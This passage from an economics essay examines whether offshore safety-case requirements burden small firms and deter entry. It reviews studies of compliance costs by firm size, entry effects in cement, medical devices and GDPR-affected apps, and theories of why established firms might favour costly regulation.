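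A deadline is riskier if the difference comes from the regulator's reasonable trust in firms it knows. In the example with units of evidence, a 12-month limit would leave the regulator with 13 of the 16 units it wanted from the newcomer. The regulator would then have to refuse the application or accept weaker evidence than it demands from others. It would do better to help newcomers build a record sooner, for example by letting them start with a small or low-risk operation. It could also accept another regulator's findings, as European countries did with Part A of the railway certificate.

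If a competitor controls the decision, better guidance and more staff won't help much, because the competitor gains from every month of delay. The government has to give the decision to someone independent. We could test for this problem by checking whether the company is slow with all unfamiliar applicants or only with its rivals. A regulator's distrust should also fade as a newcomer builds a good record, whereas a competitor has more reason to obstruct a successful newcomer.

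Taking the decision away from a competitor may not be enough if that competitor controls something else applicants need. A train company can't get a certificate without trained drivers, and an established company may own the classrooms and simulators. Britain therefore made a second set of regulations in 2006 that gave train companies a right to fair access to training and let them appeal to the rail regulator if anyone refused it.

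## Evidence from other industries on firm size and entry

Offshore oil and nuclear power have too few companies to reveal a general pattern. Economists have used much larger samples from other kinds of regulation to study whether complying costs small firms more for their size, and whether costlier approval reduces the number of firms that enter a market. Either effect can occur without the other. A small firm might pay more for its size and still enter, and a rule might deter newcomers even though existing small firms comply cheaply.

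### Estimating compliance costs from payrolls

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2026), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated what American firms spend on compliance from the jobs they pay people to do. They identified 829 regulation-related tasks in a database of 19,636 tasks that workers perform in different occupations, and used them to calculate the share of each occupation's time spent on regulatory work. Compliance officers had the highest share, at 34.3 per cent. The researchers took the wages that each firm paid in each occupation from government surveys of about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014.

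If a firm pays $2 million in wages, including $100,000 to a compliance officer, and nobody else does regulatory work, the method counts $34,300 as compliance cost, or 1.7 per cent of the wage bill. The average firm spent 1.34 per cent on regulatory work under the narrowest definition and 3.33 per cent under a broad one that includes tax.

Trebbi and colleagues found that the share of wages spent on compliance rises until a firm has about 500 employees and then declines. At the peak, it is 47 per cent higher than in the smallest firms and 18 per cent higher than in the largest. On the narrow definition, firms with one or two employees spend about 1.1 per cent of their wages on compliance, and firms with about 500 spend 1.67 per cent. If every firm paid the average wage in the sample, compliance would cost roughly $480 a worker in the smallest firms, $730 in those with about 500 employees and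 $620 in the largest.

The largest firms spend about 15 per cent less of their wage bill on compliance than firms with 500 employees. This saving is modest, but it supports the complaint about safety cases. Specialists do almost three times as large a share of the compliance work at firms with 5,000 employees as at firms with 50, and firms that operate in several states also seem to concentrate the work at a few of their sites. A company saves in the same way when it does one hazard analysis for ten platforms.

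Among smaller firms, the burden rises with size, which is harder to reconcile with the complaint. The smallest firms bear the lightest burden, probably because many American rules exempt them. To check this, Trebbi and colleagues separated tasks that firms do more of when agencies add requirements from tasks they do more of when agencies hire more enforcement staff. The first kind accounted for 97 per cent of the difference in burden between the smallest firms and those with about 500 employees. The researchers concluded that small firms spend less because the rules require less of them, not because inspectors overlook them.

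The 97 per cent is weaker evidence for exemptions than it looks, because the same tasks also account for nearly all of the decline between medium and large firms, and few rules are lighter for large firms than for medium ones. The figure shows which kind of work differs between firms, but not why.

Small American firms have low costs, but they benefit from exemptions that British offshore law doesn't give small operators. Their costs are therefore a poor guide to what a small company pays for a safety case. If Congress removed the exemptions, the smallest firms might have the highest costs.

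### What the payroll figures leave out

The method picks up changes in regulation. In oil and gas extraction, compliance work fell after a 2005 law exempted the industry from some environmental rules, and rose quickly after the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, when the government tightened offshore regulation.

Trebbi and colleagues' method would have left out the physical work that accounted for most of what North Sea companies spent because of their safety cases. They count wages and, in one version, tools and equipment, which raise the total by about a fifth without removing the upside-down U. They don't count structures such as reinforced walls, or outside advisers. Advisers account for 2.8 per cent of compliance costs in American finance and 8.7 per cent in manufacturing, according to industry surveys. The share would probably be higher for a company with one platform that hires consultants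 to write its safety case.

The method also assumes that people in the same occupation spend the same share of their time on regulation whatever the size of the firm. Trebbi and colleagues tested this with 14 million job advertisements and found that medium-sized firms asked for the most regulatory skills, which suggests that the true peak is even sharper. But small business owners don't advertise for the paperwork they do themselves, so the test misses those hours.

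For a newcomer, the most important omissions from the payroll data are the costs of learning the rules, setting up a compliance system and getting to know the regulator. The data cover only existing firms and don't separate these one-off costs from routine work. If a rule were so expensive that no firm with fewer than 100 workers could survive it, the data would include no firms of that size, and the remaining firms might all have quite low costs. The average burden among small firms can therefore be low even when the barrier to entry is severe.

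The upside-down U is clear in finance and retail but less pronounced in manufacturing and utilities, which are more like the industries that use safety cases.

### Older estimates and the case for exemptions

Older estimates suggested that small firms had the highest costs. *The Impact of Regulatory Costs on Small Firms* (Crain and Crain, 2010), a report for the U.S. Small Business Administration, estimated that federal regulation cost $10,585 per employee in firms with fewer than 20 workers, $7,454 in firms with 20 to 499, and $7,755 in firms with 500 or more. The middle group had the lowest cost in that report, but Trebbi and colleagues found the highest burden at the upper end of the same range.

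Critics, including the Congressional Research Service, objected mainly to the report's national total of $1.75 trillion. About 70 per cent of that came from comparing countries on a World Bank index of regulatory quality, which is based largely on opinions. This is a serious problem for the total, but it doesn't explain the gap between small and large firms, because the disputed part was higher per employee in large firms. The gap came mostly from environmental rules, which Crain and Crain estimated to cost $4,101 per employee in the smallest firms and $883 in the largest. Their conclusion about small firms therefore depends on how accurately they divided environmental costs between firms.

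A 1995 study by Hopkins, which Trebbi and colleagues cite, found that paperwork and tax compliance cost the smallest firms about twice as much as the largest, relative to sales. Few firms are exempt from tax, so exemptions would not hide the advantage of size. Trebbi and colleagues still found an upside-down U when they included tax work. But small businesses often pay an outside accountant to do their taxes, an expense the payroll method leaves out, so the two findings may conflict less than they seem to.

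If compliance costs small firms more relative to their size, governments have a reason to exempt them. AcaWiki's *Does Size Matter?* summarises a review of small-business exemptions by C. Steven Bradford, who found economies of scale in compliance that persisted long after a rule was introduced. Bradford argued that exemptions are efficient when compliance has a fixed cost and the benefit of regulating a firm grows with its size. For example, if a rule costs every firm $50,000 and prevents $1,000 of harm per worker, it is worth applying only to firms with more than 50 workers. The case for an exemption is less clear once the cost of deciding which firms qualify is included.

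This argument is weak for safety cases because the potential harm depends more on the installation than on the size of the company. The explosion on Piper Alpha could have killed as many men even if Occidental had owned nothing else. A regulator could sensibly require less for a small or simple installation, but not for a large one just because a small company runs it.

Exemptions also give firms a reason to stay small. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, estimated the cost of American disclosure and governance rules from how many companies kept the value of their publicly traded shares just below the thresholds for those rules. One rule, which applies above $75 million, requires an outside auditor to check a company's internal controls, much as offshore operators must have their safety management systems audited. According to a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog,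 the estimated cost of this rule for a company near the threshold is $122,000 a year, or 1.3 per cent of earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

These estimates are 10 to 70 per cent lower than those from surveys and earlier studies, partly because they subtract any benefit a company gets from complying. Another reason is that companies asking for relief may exaggerate their costs in surveys. Much of the evidence on approval costs for oil companies and device makers comes from surveys, so those figures may also be too high.

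Ewens and colleagues also examined private companies' decisions to sell shares to the public for the first time, which is close to entry. Among 10,877 companies with venture capital, removing all the regulatory costs the study measured would raise the average likelihood of going public from 2.47 to 3.72 per cent. The same costs had no significant effect on public companies' decisions to go private, probably because some are one-off costs those companies had already paid. Rising regulatory costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of American public companies.

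### Rules that resemble a safety case

No study cited here measures how a safety case requirement changed the number of firms entering an industry. The research on offshore oil, nuclear power and railways covers costs, delays and the quality of regulation. We therefore have to rely on studies of other rules, which are more useful the more closely those rules resemble a safety case requirement.

Ryan's work on cement and Rogers's work on medical devices are the closest matches. Two other studies concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) counted mobile apps, and *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied companies that supply websites with technology such as advertising tools.

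| Study | Does approval come before operation? | Is the cost fixed? | Does the firm make its own argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan, new cement plants | Yes | Mostly, for each plant | Partly: it commissions reports on the plant's effects and has the plant tested |
| Rogers, high-risk medical devices | Yes | Mostly, for each product | Largely: it must provide clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective |
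| Janßen and colleagues, apps | No | Partly, for each developer and each app | Slightly: it chooses how to protect data but needs no regulator's agreement |
| Johnson and colleagues, web suppliers | No | Partly, for each supplier | Slightly, as for apps |

Trebbi and colleagues mention two older studies of entry with similar findings. List and colleagues (2003) found that air quality rules greatly reduced the number of new plants in New York State in the 1980s, and Thomas (1990) found that FDA regulation had large negative effects on small drug companies.

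### Cement plants after 1990

Ryan estimates that the average sunk cost of entering American cement markets rose by 22 per cent after the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. The estimate reflects sharp falls in both entry and exit. Ryan counted 15 entries between 1980 and the amendments, and four from then until the data end in 1999. Exits fell even more, from 51 to six.

Cement is expensive to transport, so plants compete mostly within their own region. Ryan used his model to simulate one of these regional markets under each period's entry costs, keeping everything else the same.

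Ryan simulated a market that started with two established firms and two potential entrants. With the old entry costs, the market had four firms in about 132 of 200 periods. With the new, higher costs, it had four firms in only 78 periods, and the price was about $1.44 a ton (roughly 2 per cent) higher. The largest established firm gained about $33 million over the whole simulation, far more than the $5 million to $10 million that the industry expected to pay for the operating permit the amendments required every large polluter to hold. When Ryan started with an empty market, so that every firm had to pay the higher entry cost, profits fell. Firms benefit from a costly entry requirement mainly when they entered before it began, as in the simple model of entry with an exemption.

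The estimated gain of $33 million has a standard error of $19 million, so the true gain could be close to zero. The increase in entry costs is more certain, but Ryan had no comparison group because the amendments applied to the whole country. Cement prices were also lower in the 1990s than for most of the 1980s, which could have discouraged new plants.

Demand soon recovered, however. Americans used 44 per cent more cement in 1998 than in 1991, while the capacity of domestic plants grew by only 4 per cent. Imports tripled and met much of the extra demand. This is consistent with Ryan's conclusion that building a new plant had become harder, although firms may have found it cheaper to import. Ryan assumes that demand doesn't grow, so his model can't be used to decide between these explanations.

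The estimate may also include the cost of uncertainty. The government took 12 years to set final limits for the newly regulated pollutants, so a firm that entered in the mid-1990s built its plant without knowing the limits it would have to meet. Existing firms could reasonably hope for an exemption. A company that builds before the regulator accepts its safety case takes a similar risk.

Ryan estimated that the amendments cost the cement market at least $810 million, but he did not count the benefits of cleaner air, so they could still have been worthwhile.

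### Medical devices in a lighter class

The FDA puts medical devices into three classes. Approval for a high-risk (Class III) device costs its maker about $75 million on average. Clearance for a moderate-risk (Class II) device costs about $24 million, because the maker usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. These averages come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies and include all FDA-related costs.

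Rogers studied 12 types of device, including soft contact lenses, that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Unlike Ryan, Rogers could compare them with products whose rules hadn't changed. He used three comparison groups: types with similar histories of patents and new products, types that treat similar ailments, and types that the FDA moved later.

After the change, the number of new companies applying to sell each type of device rose by 600 per cent from 0.1 a year, which is an increase from about one a decade to about seven. Across all 12 types, it would be an increase from about one a year to eight. That is a large change for these small markets, but the number of new companies is still small, which is easy to miss from the percentage alone.

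Companies that already sold other devices also moved into the newly reclassified types, and they may have accounted for most of the new products. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, notes that in an earlier draft only about 30 per cent of the additional devices came from new entrants. Lighter approval therefore helped both newcomers and established companies enter new markets. Both kinds of entry increase competition, although expansion by established companies does not fit the usual picture of a start-up that regulation had kept out.

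Inexperienced companies nevertheless responded most. New submissions rose by about 850 per cent among the companies with the least experience of FDA reviews, and by about 50 per cent among those with the most. The newcomers also seem to have been mostly independent companies, rather than subsidiaries that large companies had created to avoid legal liability. Rogers checked 20 new makers of spinal implants and found only one such subsidiary.

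The effect on prices is less clear. A Cato Institute (2023) summary of an earlier version of the paper reported that entry by new firms rose tenfold and that the prices of procedures using the devices fell by 40 per cent. The December 2025 version uses a national database of insurance claims and finds no measurable change in price. Neither result is strong evidence about prices, because the earlier one is based on claims from one university hospital system and the later one covers only the three of 12 device types that could be linked to procedures.

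When the FDA moved other devices from Class II to Class I, which generally requires no review before sale, the prices of related procedures fell by 32 per cent. The number of new firms filing patents for these devices rose by 72 per cent. (Rogers had to use patents here because makers of Class I devices don't submit applications for the FDA to count.)

These findings come from relaxing a rule for established technology, and imposing one on a new industry might have a different effect. The FDA reclassified devices whose risks it thought it could manage with lighter rules, so Fiedler argues that the results for Class III probably don't apply to other high-risk devices. Some companies could also respond quickly because they had a product ready or already sold it in Europe. Companies in a new industry would not have finished products ready when the rules changed.

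Class II also lets a newcomer rely on what the FDA has already accepted from another firm. Sizewell C gained a similar advantage by using a reactor design that ONR had already assessed. The increase in entry may therefore be due as much to the chance to follow an approved product as to lower costs and shorter delays, and Rogers's figures don't separate these effects.

Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries and deaths after device types moved from Class III to Class II, but his preferred comparison suggests that hospitalisations may have risen. The results were better for device types that had been on the market for more than about 30 years, for which he estimates that the share of serious events among all reported problems fell.

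### Apps and web suppliers under the GDPR

The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. It gave people more control over their personal data and required companies to protect it, with fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of annual revenue, whichever is larger. App developers don't need a regulator's approval before launching a product, so the GDPR is a poor proxy for a safety case requirement, but it is still useful evidence about what happens when a compliance cost falls on very small businesses.

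Janßen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third during 2018, and quarterly launches of new apps fell by 47 per cent. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps that became successful also fell, by more than 40 per cent. Average use per new app rose, as we would expect if higher costs meant that an app needed more users to be worth launching.

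A response from the University of Oxford (2022) gives a different explanation for the disappearance of existing apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove apps whose developers had not updated them, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. The number of apps in its store fell by 116,654 in one day, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, had no comparable drop in 2018. Europe also provided less than 18 per cent of the Google store's revenue, so it is doubtful that a European law could have driven out a third of the world's apps.

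This objection to the exit figure is convincing, but it is less so for the entry figure. Launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's clear-out can't have been responsible. They started falling before the law took effect, perhaps because developers had known about it since 2016 or because the market was already slowing. Janßen and colleagues could not easily find apps that the law didn't affect, since it protects Europeans wherever the developer is based. Without such apps for comparison, we can't say how much of the 47 per cent fall in entry the GDPR caused.

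Their survey of 650 German developers is more direct evidence that the rule caused some of the fall. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. The survey left out developers who had gone out of business, so it may understate the effect. But developers who dislike the rule may be quick to blame it, which would overstate the effect.

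The GDPR gave developers a reason to give up on an app besides compliance costs, because it also restricted what they could do with personal data. Of the developers who relied on advertising, 38 per cent said their revenue had fallen. A safety case can force a company to spend more or wait longer, but it doesn't usually take away a source of income.

The study of web suppliers covers existing companies, not entry. Johnson and colleagues recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used. They found that in the week after the law took effect, the websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for visitors from the European Union. The websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. However, Janßen and colleagues say that an earlier version of the research found that the reduction in suppliers was temporary.

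In this case small suppliers lost business because of their customers' choices, without any regulator turning them down. Under a safety case regime, an operator that has to justify its equipment to a regulator may similarly prefer a manufacturer whose products already appear in accepted safety cases, even if a newcomer's product is just as safe. Counting the operators in an industry would not reveal this effect, because the firms it keeps out are suppliers.

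## Why established firms might welcome the duty

In Ryan's simulation of a cement market, the largest established firm gained about $33 million when new plants became more expensive to build. A firm that expects such a gain has a reason to support a costly rule. Critics, drawing on an economic theory more than 50 years old, suspect that established firms support safety cases for this reason.

### Regulation that an industry wants

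In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that industries usually seek regulation and benefit from it. A government can forbid people to compete, which a company can't do. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to use that power to control the entry of new firms. He thought a subsidy would be worth less to established firms, because new firms would enter to claim a share. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start in the United States since 1938.

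Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, so railways had the most to gain from strict limits in states where rail journeys were short. The limits were stricter there. Where the average rail journey was 100 miles longer, the limit for a four-wheel truck was about 2,900 pounds higher, after allowing for the quality of the roads and the number of trucks on farms. The test is useful because it doesn't depend on what the railways said about their motives.

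The article's most famous line is that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". A later appraisal in ProMarket, an online economics publication, objects that "as a rule" is too strong. The economist Sam Peltzman has proposed a more moderate version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which a rule can make people safer and still favour large firms. Large drug companies, for example, can afford the FDA's requirements more easily than small companies can. This version fits safety cases better because it doesn't require showing that the safety benefits are a pretence.

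Stigler also thought that politics gives small firms more influence than they would have in an unregulated market. When the American government divided oil import quotas among refineries in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8 per cent. A government that requires safety cases might therefore exempt small firms, which could leave large firms worse off.

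In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the American economist Bruce Yandle explained how a rule that benefits a few firms can win public support. His example was laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about the Baptists' reasons.

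Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s. He expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove costly rules, but some feared losing those rules.

Offshore workers are the obvious candidates for the Baptists' role in supporting safety cases. About 1,100 of them returned questionnaires for HSE's 1995 evaluation, and 72 per cent said the requirement made them more confident that companies were controlling the risks. But almost any useful safety rule has sincere supporters, and most rules cost some firms more than others. The pattern Yandle describes could therefore appear even if no company supported the rule in order to harm a competitor.

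### When a costly rule raises profits

Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, worked out when a firm would gain from a rule that raises everyone's costs. It gains if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost, with the firm's output unchanged. This follows from the definition of profit. If the firm sells x units at a price p and an average cost AC, its profit is x(p − AC), and the rule changes that by:

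x × (change in p − change in AC)

If the firm then changes its output, it will do so only to earn more, so its gain will be at least this large.

Suppose a safety case duty costs every firm £10 million a year. A large firm that makes 10 million units pays £1 a unit, while a small firm that makes 1 million pays £10. The small firm can't afford this and leaves the market. The table shows what happens to the large firm if it keeps its output the same.

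| | Price rises by £3 | Price rises by 50p |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue | £30 million | £5 million |
| Cost of the duty | £10 million | £10 million |
| Change in yearly profit | £20 million gain | £5 million loss |

The large firm breaks even if the price rises by £1. How far the price rises after the small firm leaves depends on how customers respond to higher prices. If each £1 increase makes them buy 333,000 fewer units, the price has to rise by £3 to reduce demand by the million units the small firm used to sell. If they can easily switch to imports and buy 2 million fewer units for each £1 increase, the price has to rise by 50p.

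The large firm's own cost matters just as much. If it already does most of the analysis for its own purposes, the duty might add only £2 million a year to its costs, or 20p a unit. It would gain £3 million a year even if the price rose by only 50p. Salop and Scheffman note that a rule can cost one firm very little and still be extremely expensive for its competitors.

In their general model, a firm can gain even if none of its rivals leaves the market. They mention a court case in which a large coal producer allegedly encouraged the miners' union to push up wages. Higher wages make each extra ton more expensive, so the other producers cut their output and the price rises. A safety case mostly doesn't have this effect, because its cost doesn't depend on output. If the small firm in our example could find the £10 million, it would go on making 1 million units, the price would stay the same,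 and the large firm would lose £10 million. A large firm therefore gains from a safety case duty only if the duty drives out existing competitors or discourages new ones.

The large firm's gain may also be temporary unless newcomers have to start small. A newcomer able to make 10 million units would also pay only £1 a unit, and the higher price might attract it.

Oil producers sell at a world price, so losing competitors would do little to raise the price they receive. An established producer might still benefit if fewer companies bid against it for drilling rights, or if companies that left sold their fields cheaply. Firms that hire out drilling rigs are more likely to gain from higher prices, because a shortage of acceptable rigs in one region can raise the daily rate there, at least until owners bring in rigs from elsewhere.

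### Share prices and the cotton dust rule

Economists have tested the theory most directly on a rule limiting cotton dust in American textile mills. The dust can cause byssinosis, a lung disease. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tightened its limit. The industry's trade association challenged the rule in court, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1981. The rule resembles a safety case requirement only in being a costly safety duty, since it limited exposure and did not require firms to produce a document for a regulator to accept.

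If a rule will increase a company's profits, the company's share price should rise when investors learn the rule is coming. Maloney and McCormick (1982) used this idea to study 14 textile firms in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*. They compared the firms' monthly share returns over a year with the returns predicted from the overall stock market. Shares in both cotton firms and makers of man-made fibres did better than predicted, which suggested that investors expected the surviving firms to gain.

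Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, using daily stock returns around 17 events in the rule's history. No single event had a measurable effect, but together the events suggested that investors expected either a loss or no change. Their best estimate was that cotton firms lost about 23 per cent of their market value. Larger cotton firms had no advantage over smaller ones.

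The daily figures are more convincing, because much other news about textiles can arrive in a month, let alone a year. They are still imprecise, and investors may have adjusted their expectations gradually between the events. Both studies also depend on companies with traded shares, which excludes the small private mills that, according to the theory, should suffer most. But if the larger firms had expected to gain substantially from the closure of those mills, their shares should not have fallen by anything like 23 per cent.

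Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995), in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*, used company accounts instead of share prices. Between 1974 and 1991, the number of large textile companies in their database fell by 24 per cent, from 21 to 16, while the number of small ones fell by 43 per cent, from 81 to 46. They concluded that the rule had benefited large firms more. But among clothing makers, which they also treated as subject to the rule, the number of large companies fell slightly more than the number of small ones (48 per cent against 46).

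The timing of the losses doesn't fit their conclusion well. The number of textile companies was already falling by about 2.6 per cent a year from 1974 to 1980, before the Supreme Court's decision, and fell by about 3 per cent a year from 1980 to 1991. The decline in clothing companies slowed from 5.5 to 2.5 per cent a year. Growing competition from imports could explain most of the losses. Some companies also left the database's textile category because they merged or moved into another business rather than closed.

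Feroz and colleagues found that the surviving companies became more efficient. They explain that mills met the dust limit partly by installing modern machinery, which was also more productive. In *Cotton dust regulation* (1985), the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that the rule had cost much less than people first expected, though its cost was still very high relative to the health benefits. A company already planning to modernise would have had less reason to oppose the rule, even if every competitor survived.

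### Pay and profits in American manufacturing

Bartel and Thomas looked for similar effects across American manufacturing from 1974 to 1978 in *Predation through Regulation* (1985; journal version 1987). They distinguished what a firm pays to comply with a rule (the direct effect) from what it gains because its competitors pay more (the indirect effect). They measured the burden of environmental rules by spending on pollution control. Cost figures for OSHA's rules were scarce, so they measured that burden by the fines OSHA imposed on each industry.

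They then estimated how this burden affected pay and profits in different industries. The table shows how the effect varied with average workplace size, with other characteristics held at their averages. Only the signs and the differences between rows matter here.

| Workers per workplace | Effect on pay | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | −1.78 | −0.146 |
| 72 (the median) | 0.69 | −0.061 |
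| 111 (the average) | 2.04 | −0.033 |

Bartel and Thomas found that regulation was associated with lower pay in industries made up of very small workplaces and higher pay in industries with larger ones. Profits fell less where workplaces were larger, but they fell at every size that Bartel and Thomas reported, and the advantage of size stopped growing at about 205 workers. Profits rose only in heavily unionised industries and in those concentrated in the northern and midwestern states.

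In their summary, Bartel and Thomas conclude more confidently that large, unionised northern firms were "clearly gaining wealth" at the expense of small, non-union southern ones. When firms are compared by size alone, the evidence of a gain comes from pay rather than profits. Bartel and Thomas suggest that unions may have captured most of the extra money, or that the profit data were too poor to show a gain. If workers did capture most of the money, unions had a stronger reason than companies to support the rules.

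The figures also compare different industries, whereas the theory is about large and small firms competing in the same industry. An industry with large workplaces might have coped better with regulation for some other reason. Bartel and Thomas cite a 1982 study by Neumann and Nelson, which found that small coal mines closed because of a 1969 safety law. That finding is closer to a test of the theory, at least of its claim that competitors suffer.

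Uneven enforcement can create the same advantage as uneven costs. Bartel and Thomas found that OSHA inspected industries with small workplaces more intensively relative to their number of workers, although this difference had largely disappeared by 1978. Stricter pollution limits for new plants also protected older factories in the north.

### What North Sea managers said in 1995

The interviews for HSE's evaluation are the best record of what established firms thought of safety cases after using them. Between February and April 1995, the Aberdeen researchers spoke to 78 people at 25 companies, from board members to the managers of individual platforms. Most supported both the idea of a safety case and the regulations. Only one company, a drilling contractor, was generally negative, mainly because it thought the rules suited production platforms better than drilling rigs.

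A few managers, all at the largest oil and gas companies, said their experience of safety cases gave them a competitive advantage in other markets. This doesn't show that safety cases protect them from new competitors in Britain, because a company might win a contract abroad by managing safety well without keeping any newcomer out of the North Sea. The published findings don't include having fewer British competitors, though few managers would name that as a benefit to researchers working for the regulator.

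Other managers saw a cost in using the approach abroad and said competition limited how far they could apply it in countries with less demanding laws. A company in that position would like those countries to adopt the same duty, so that its competitors would have to pay too. It might want this only to remove its disadvantage, without expecting anyone to leave the market.

Large companies complained about bureaucracy too, although it troubled smaller ones most. This is evidence against the simple theory that large firms like a rule because it is burdensome. It doesn't rule out that they would like a rule that burdened only their smaller competitors. The large firm in our example would be best off if its own cost fell to nothing while the small firm still had to pay £10 million. It would help more to know whether large companies wanted less paperwork for everyone or only for installations that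 already had accepted safety cases.

The survey has two weaknesses as a test of motive. Three smaller companies did not take part, so it probably understates opposition from smaller firms, which should object if the theory is right. Also, most of the companies had already spent the money by early 1995. A manager who thought the duty was a mistake in 1992 could reasonably prefer to keep it three years later, especially if a newcomer would have to spend the same amount.

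### The American debate after 2010

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The American government then began to consider safety cases. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010) reported that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the International Association of Drilling Contractors and a joint industry task force had recommended safety cases.

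Critics took this as a warning. Hazards' *Rotten example* (2011), an article in a British workplace safety magazine, said the American oil lobby strongly supported safety cases because they amounted to monitored self-regulation. But support was not uniform. According to the Los Angeles Times, some companies had begun to worry that a major change would delay new wells. Offshore Engineer's *Safety case may be in store for US* reported that William Reilly, who had co-chaired the presidential commission on the spill, also said in March 2011 that American companies might be reluctant.

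We lack evidence of what small independent producers asked for. The Los Angeles Times didn't name the companies with doubts, so we can't tell whether they were small. It quoted John Crum, an executive at Apache, who favoured safety cases even though he thought they were harder on the operator. The newspaper called Apache an independent, but Crum had worked on projects in British waters and the company had several regional divisions, so we can't infer from his view what a firm with two platforms off Louisiana would want. A trade body's recommendation doesn't settle the question either, because it may reflect its largest members' views or a compromise that nobody felt strongly about.

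The drilling contractors' support fits the theory best. Their association said that all but one of the ten international contractors in the Gulf had already worked under safety case rules elsewhere. Those nine would have had procedures and experienced staff, while a contractor that had worked only in American waters would have had to start from nothing. That is the kind of cost difference Salop and Scheffman describe. It shows that the international contractors had something to gain, but not that they supported the duty for that reason.

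The commission recommended stronger detailed rules, including rules on well design, plus an approach similar to the safety case. This was also less generous to industry than replacing one system with the other. In the end the United States required only safety management systems.

### Steinzor's charge that safety cases are easier

Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, thought companies liked safety cases because the system left so much up to them. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation* (2011), she objected that British safety cases were confidential and that overworked officials could do little to check whether companies followed them. The American regulator had 55 inspectors for 3,500 offshore facilities. She wanted the government to require the best available equipment and to publish companies' compliance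 documents.

Steinzor also argued that the British system tolerated too much risk, because it accepted a death rate of one worker in 1,000 and did not require companies to spend more than £1 million to save a life. The system is stricter than this suggests. One in 1,000 a year is the highest risk HSE will tolerate, and ALARP still requires companies to reduce risks that are already below that limit, which can mean spending well above £1 million per life.

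Her point about checking is stronger, though it applies better to the United States than to Britain. The Los Angeles Times reported that Britain had one inspector for every three installations, compared with one for every 56 in the United States. British inspectors challenged companies' assumptions and spent days on the rigs. But Hazards found that the number of HSE's offshore inspectors fell from 98 in 2008/09 to 83 by December 2010.

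If safety cases are easy to satisfy, they can't be much of a barrier to newcomers, so Steinzor's criticism partly conflicts with the complaint about entry. Both can be true if the first safety case is expensive to prepare but the regulator does little afterwards. An established company could like that arrangement, since it would already have paid for its first safety case and could expect few inspections.

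Weak checking may even increase a large company's advantage, because the company can copy text from one installation's safety case to the next. Steinzor gives an example from a different kind of document, BP's spill plan for the Gulf, which discussed the effects on walruses although none live there. Confidentiality also helps established companies, because a newcomer can't read their accepted cases.

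### Telling the motives apart

Companies may also support safety cases because they want to choose their own methods. The 1995 interviews are good evidence of this. The harm managers most often feared was a return to prescriptive rules, mainly because of new regulations on fire and explosion. One said these regulations could weaken the safety case itself. Companies had good reason to expect tougher rules of some kind after both Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon, so many may have preferred safety cases to detailed equipment rules even if they would have preferred no new duty at all.

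A company that works in many countries has another reason to welcome the duty, because it would rather run one system than several. Shell used safety cases in its businesses worldwide. A company that uses them where the law doesn't require them raises its own costs but not its competitors', so it must see some benefit other than putting competitors at a disadvantage. But such a company would pay little extra if another country adopted the duty, which makes it more likely to gain at its competitors' expense. The same firm can easily have both motives.

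Finally, a company may fear another company's accident. After the BP spill, the US government stopped deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, including by companies that had nothing to do with the spill. Suppose a shutdown would cost a company £400 million, and a safety case duty for every company would reduce the yearly chance of a shutdown from 4 to 1 per cent. The duty would save the company an average of £12 million a year, more than the £10 million it costs, even if no competitor left and the price didn't change.

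A company's opposition to exemptions for small firms does not show that it wants fewer competitors. It may have that motive, since in our example exempting the small firm would turn the large firm's £20 million gain into a £10 million loss. But a company that feared other companies' accidents would also oppose the exemption, because a small operator can cause a large spill.

We could learn more about established firms' motives from how they respond if the government offers to pay for small firms' safety cases. The small firms would then stay in the market and still have to analyse their hazards. An established firm worried about accidents should welcome the offer, while one that wants fewer competitors should oppose it. The table compares this offer with two other proposals.

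| Main reason for supporting safety cases | Public money for small firms' safety cases | More inspectors | Detailed equipment rules instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer competitors | Against | Depends on whose costs rise more | Depends on whose costs rise more |
| Fear of another company's accident | For | For | For, if they prevent as many accidents |
| Freedom to choose methods | No strong view | No strong view | Against |
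| One system worldwide | No strong view | No strong view | Against, unless other countries do the same |
| Light checking | No strong view | Against | Against |

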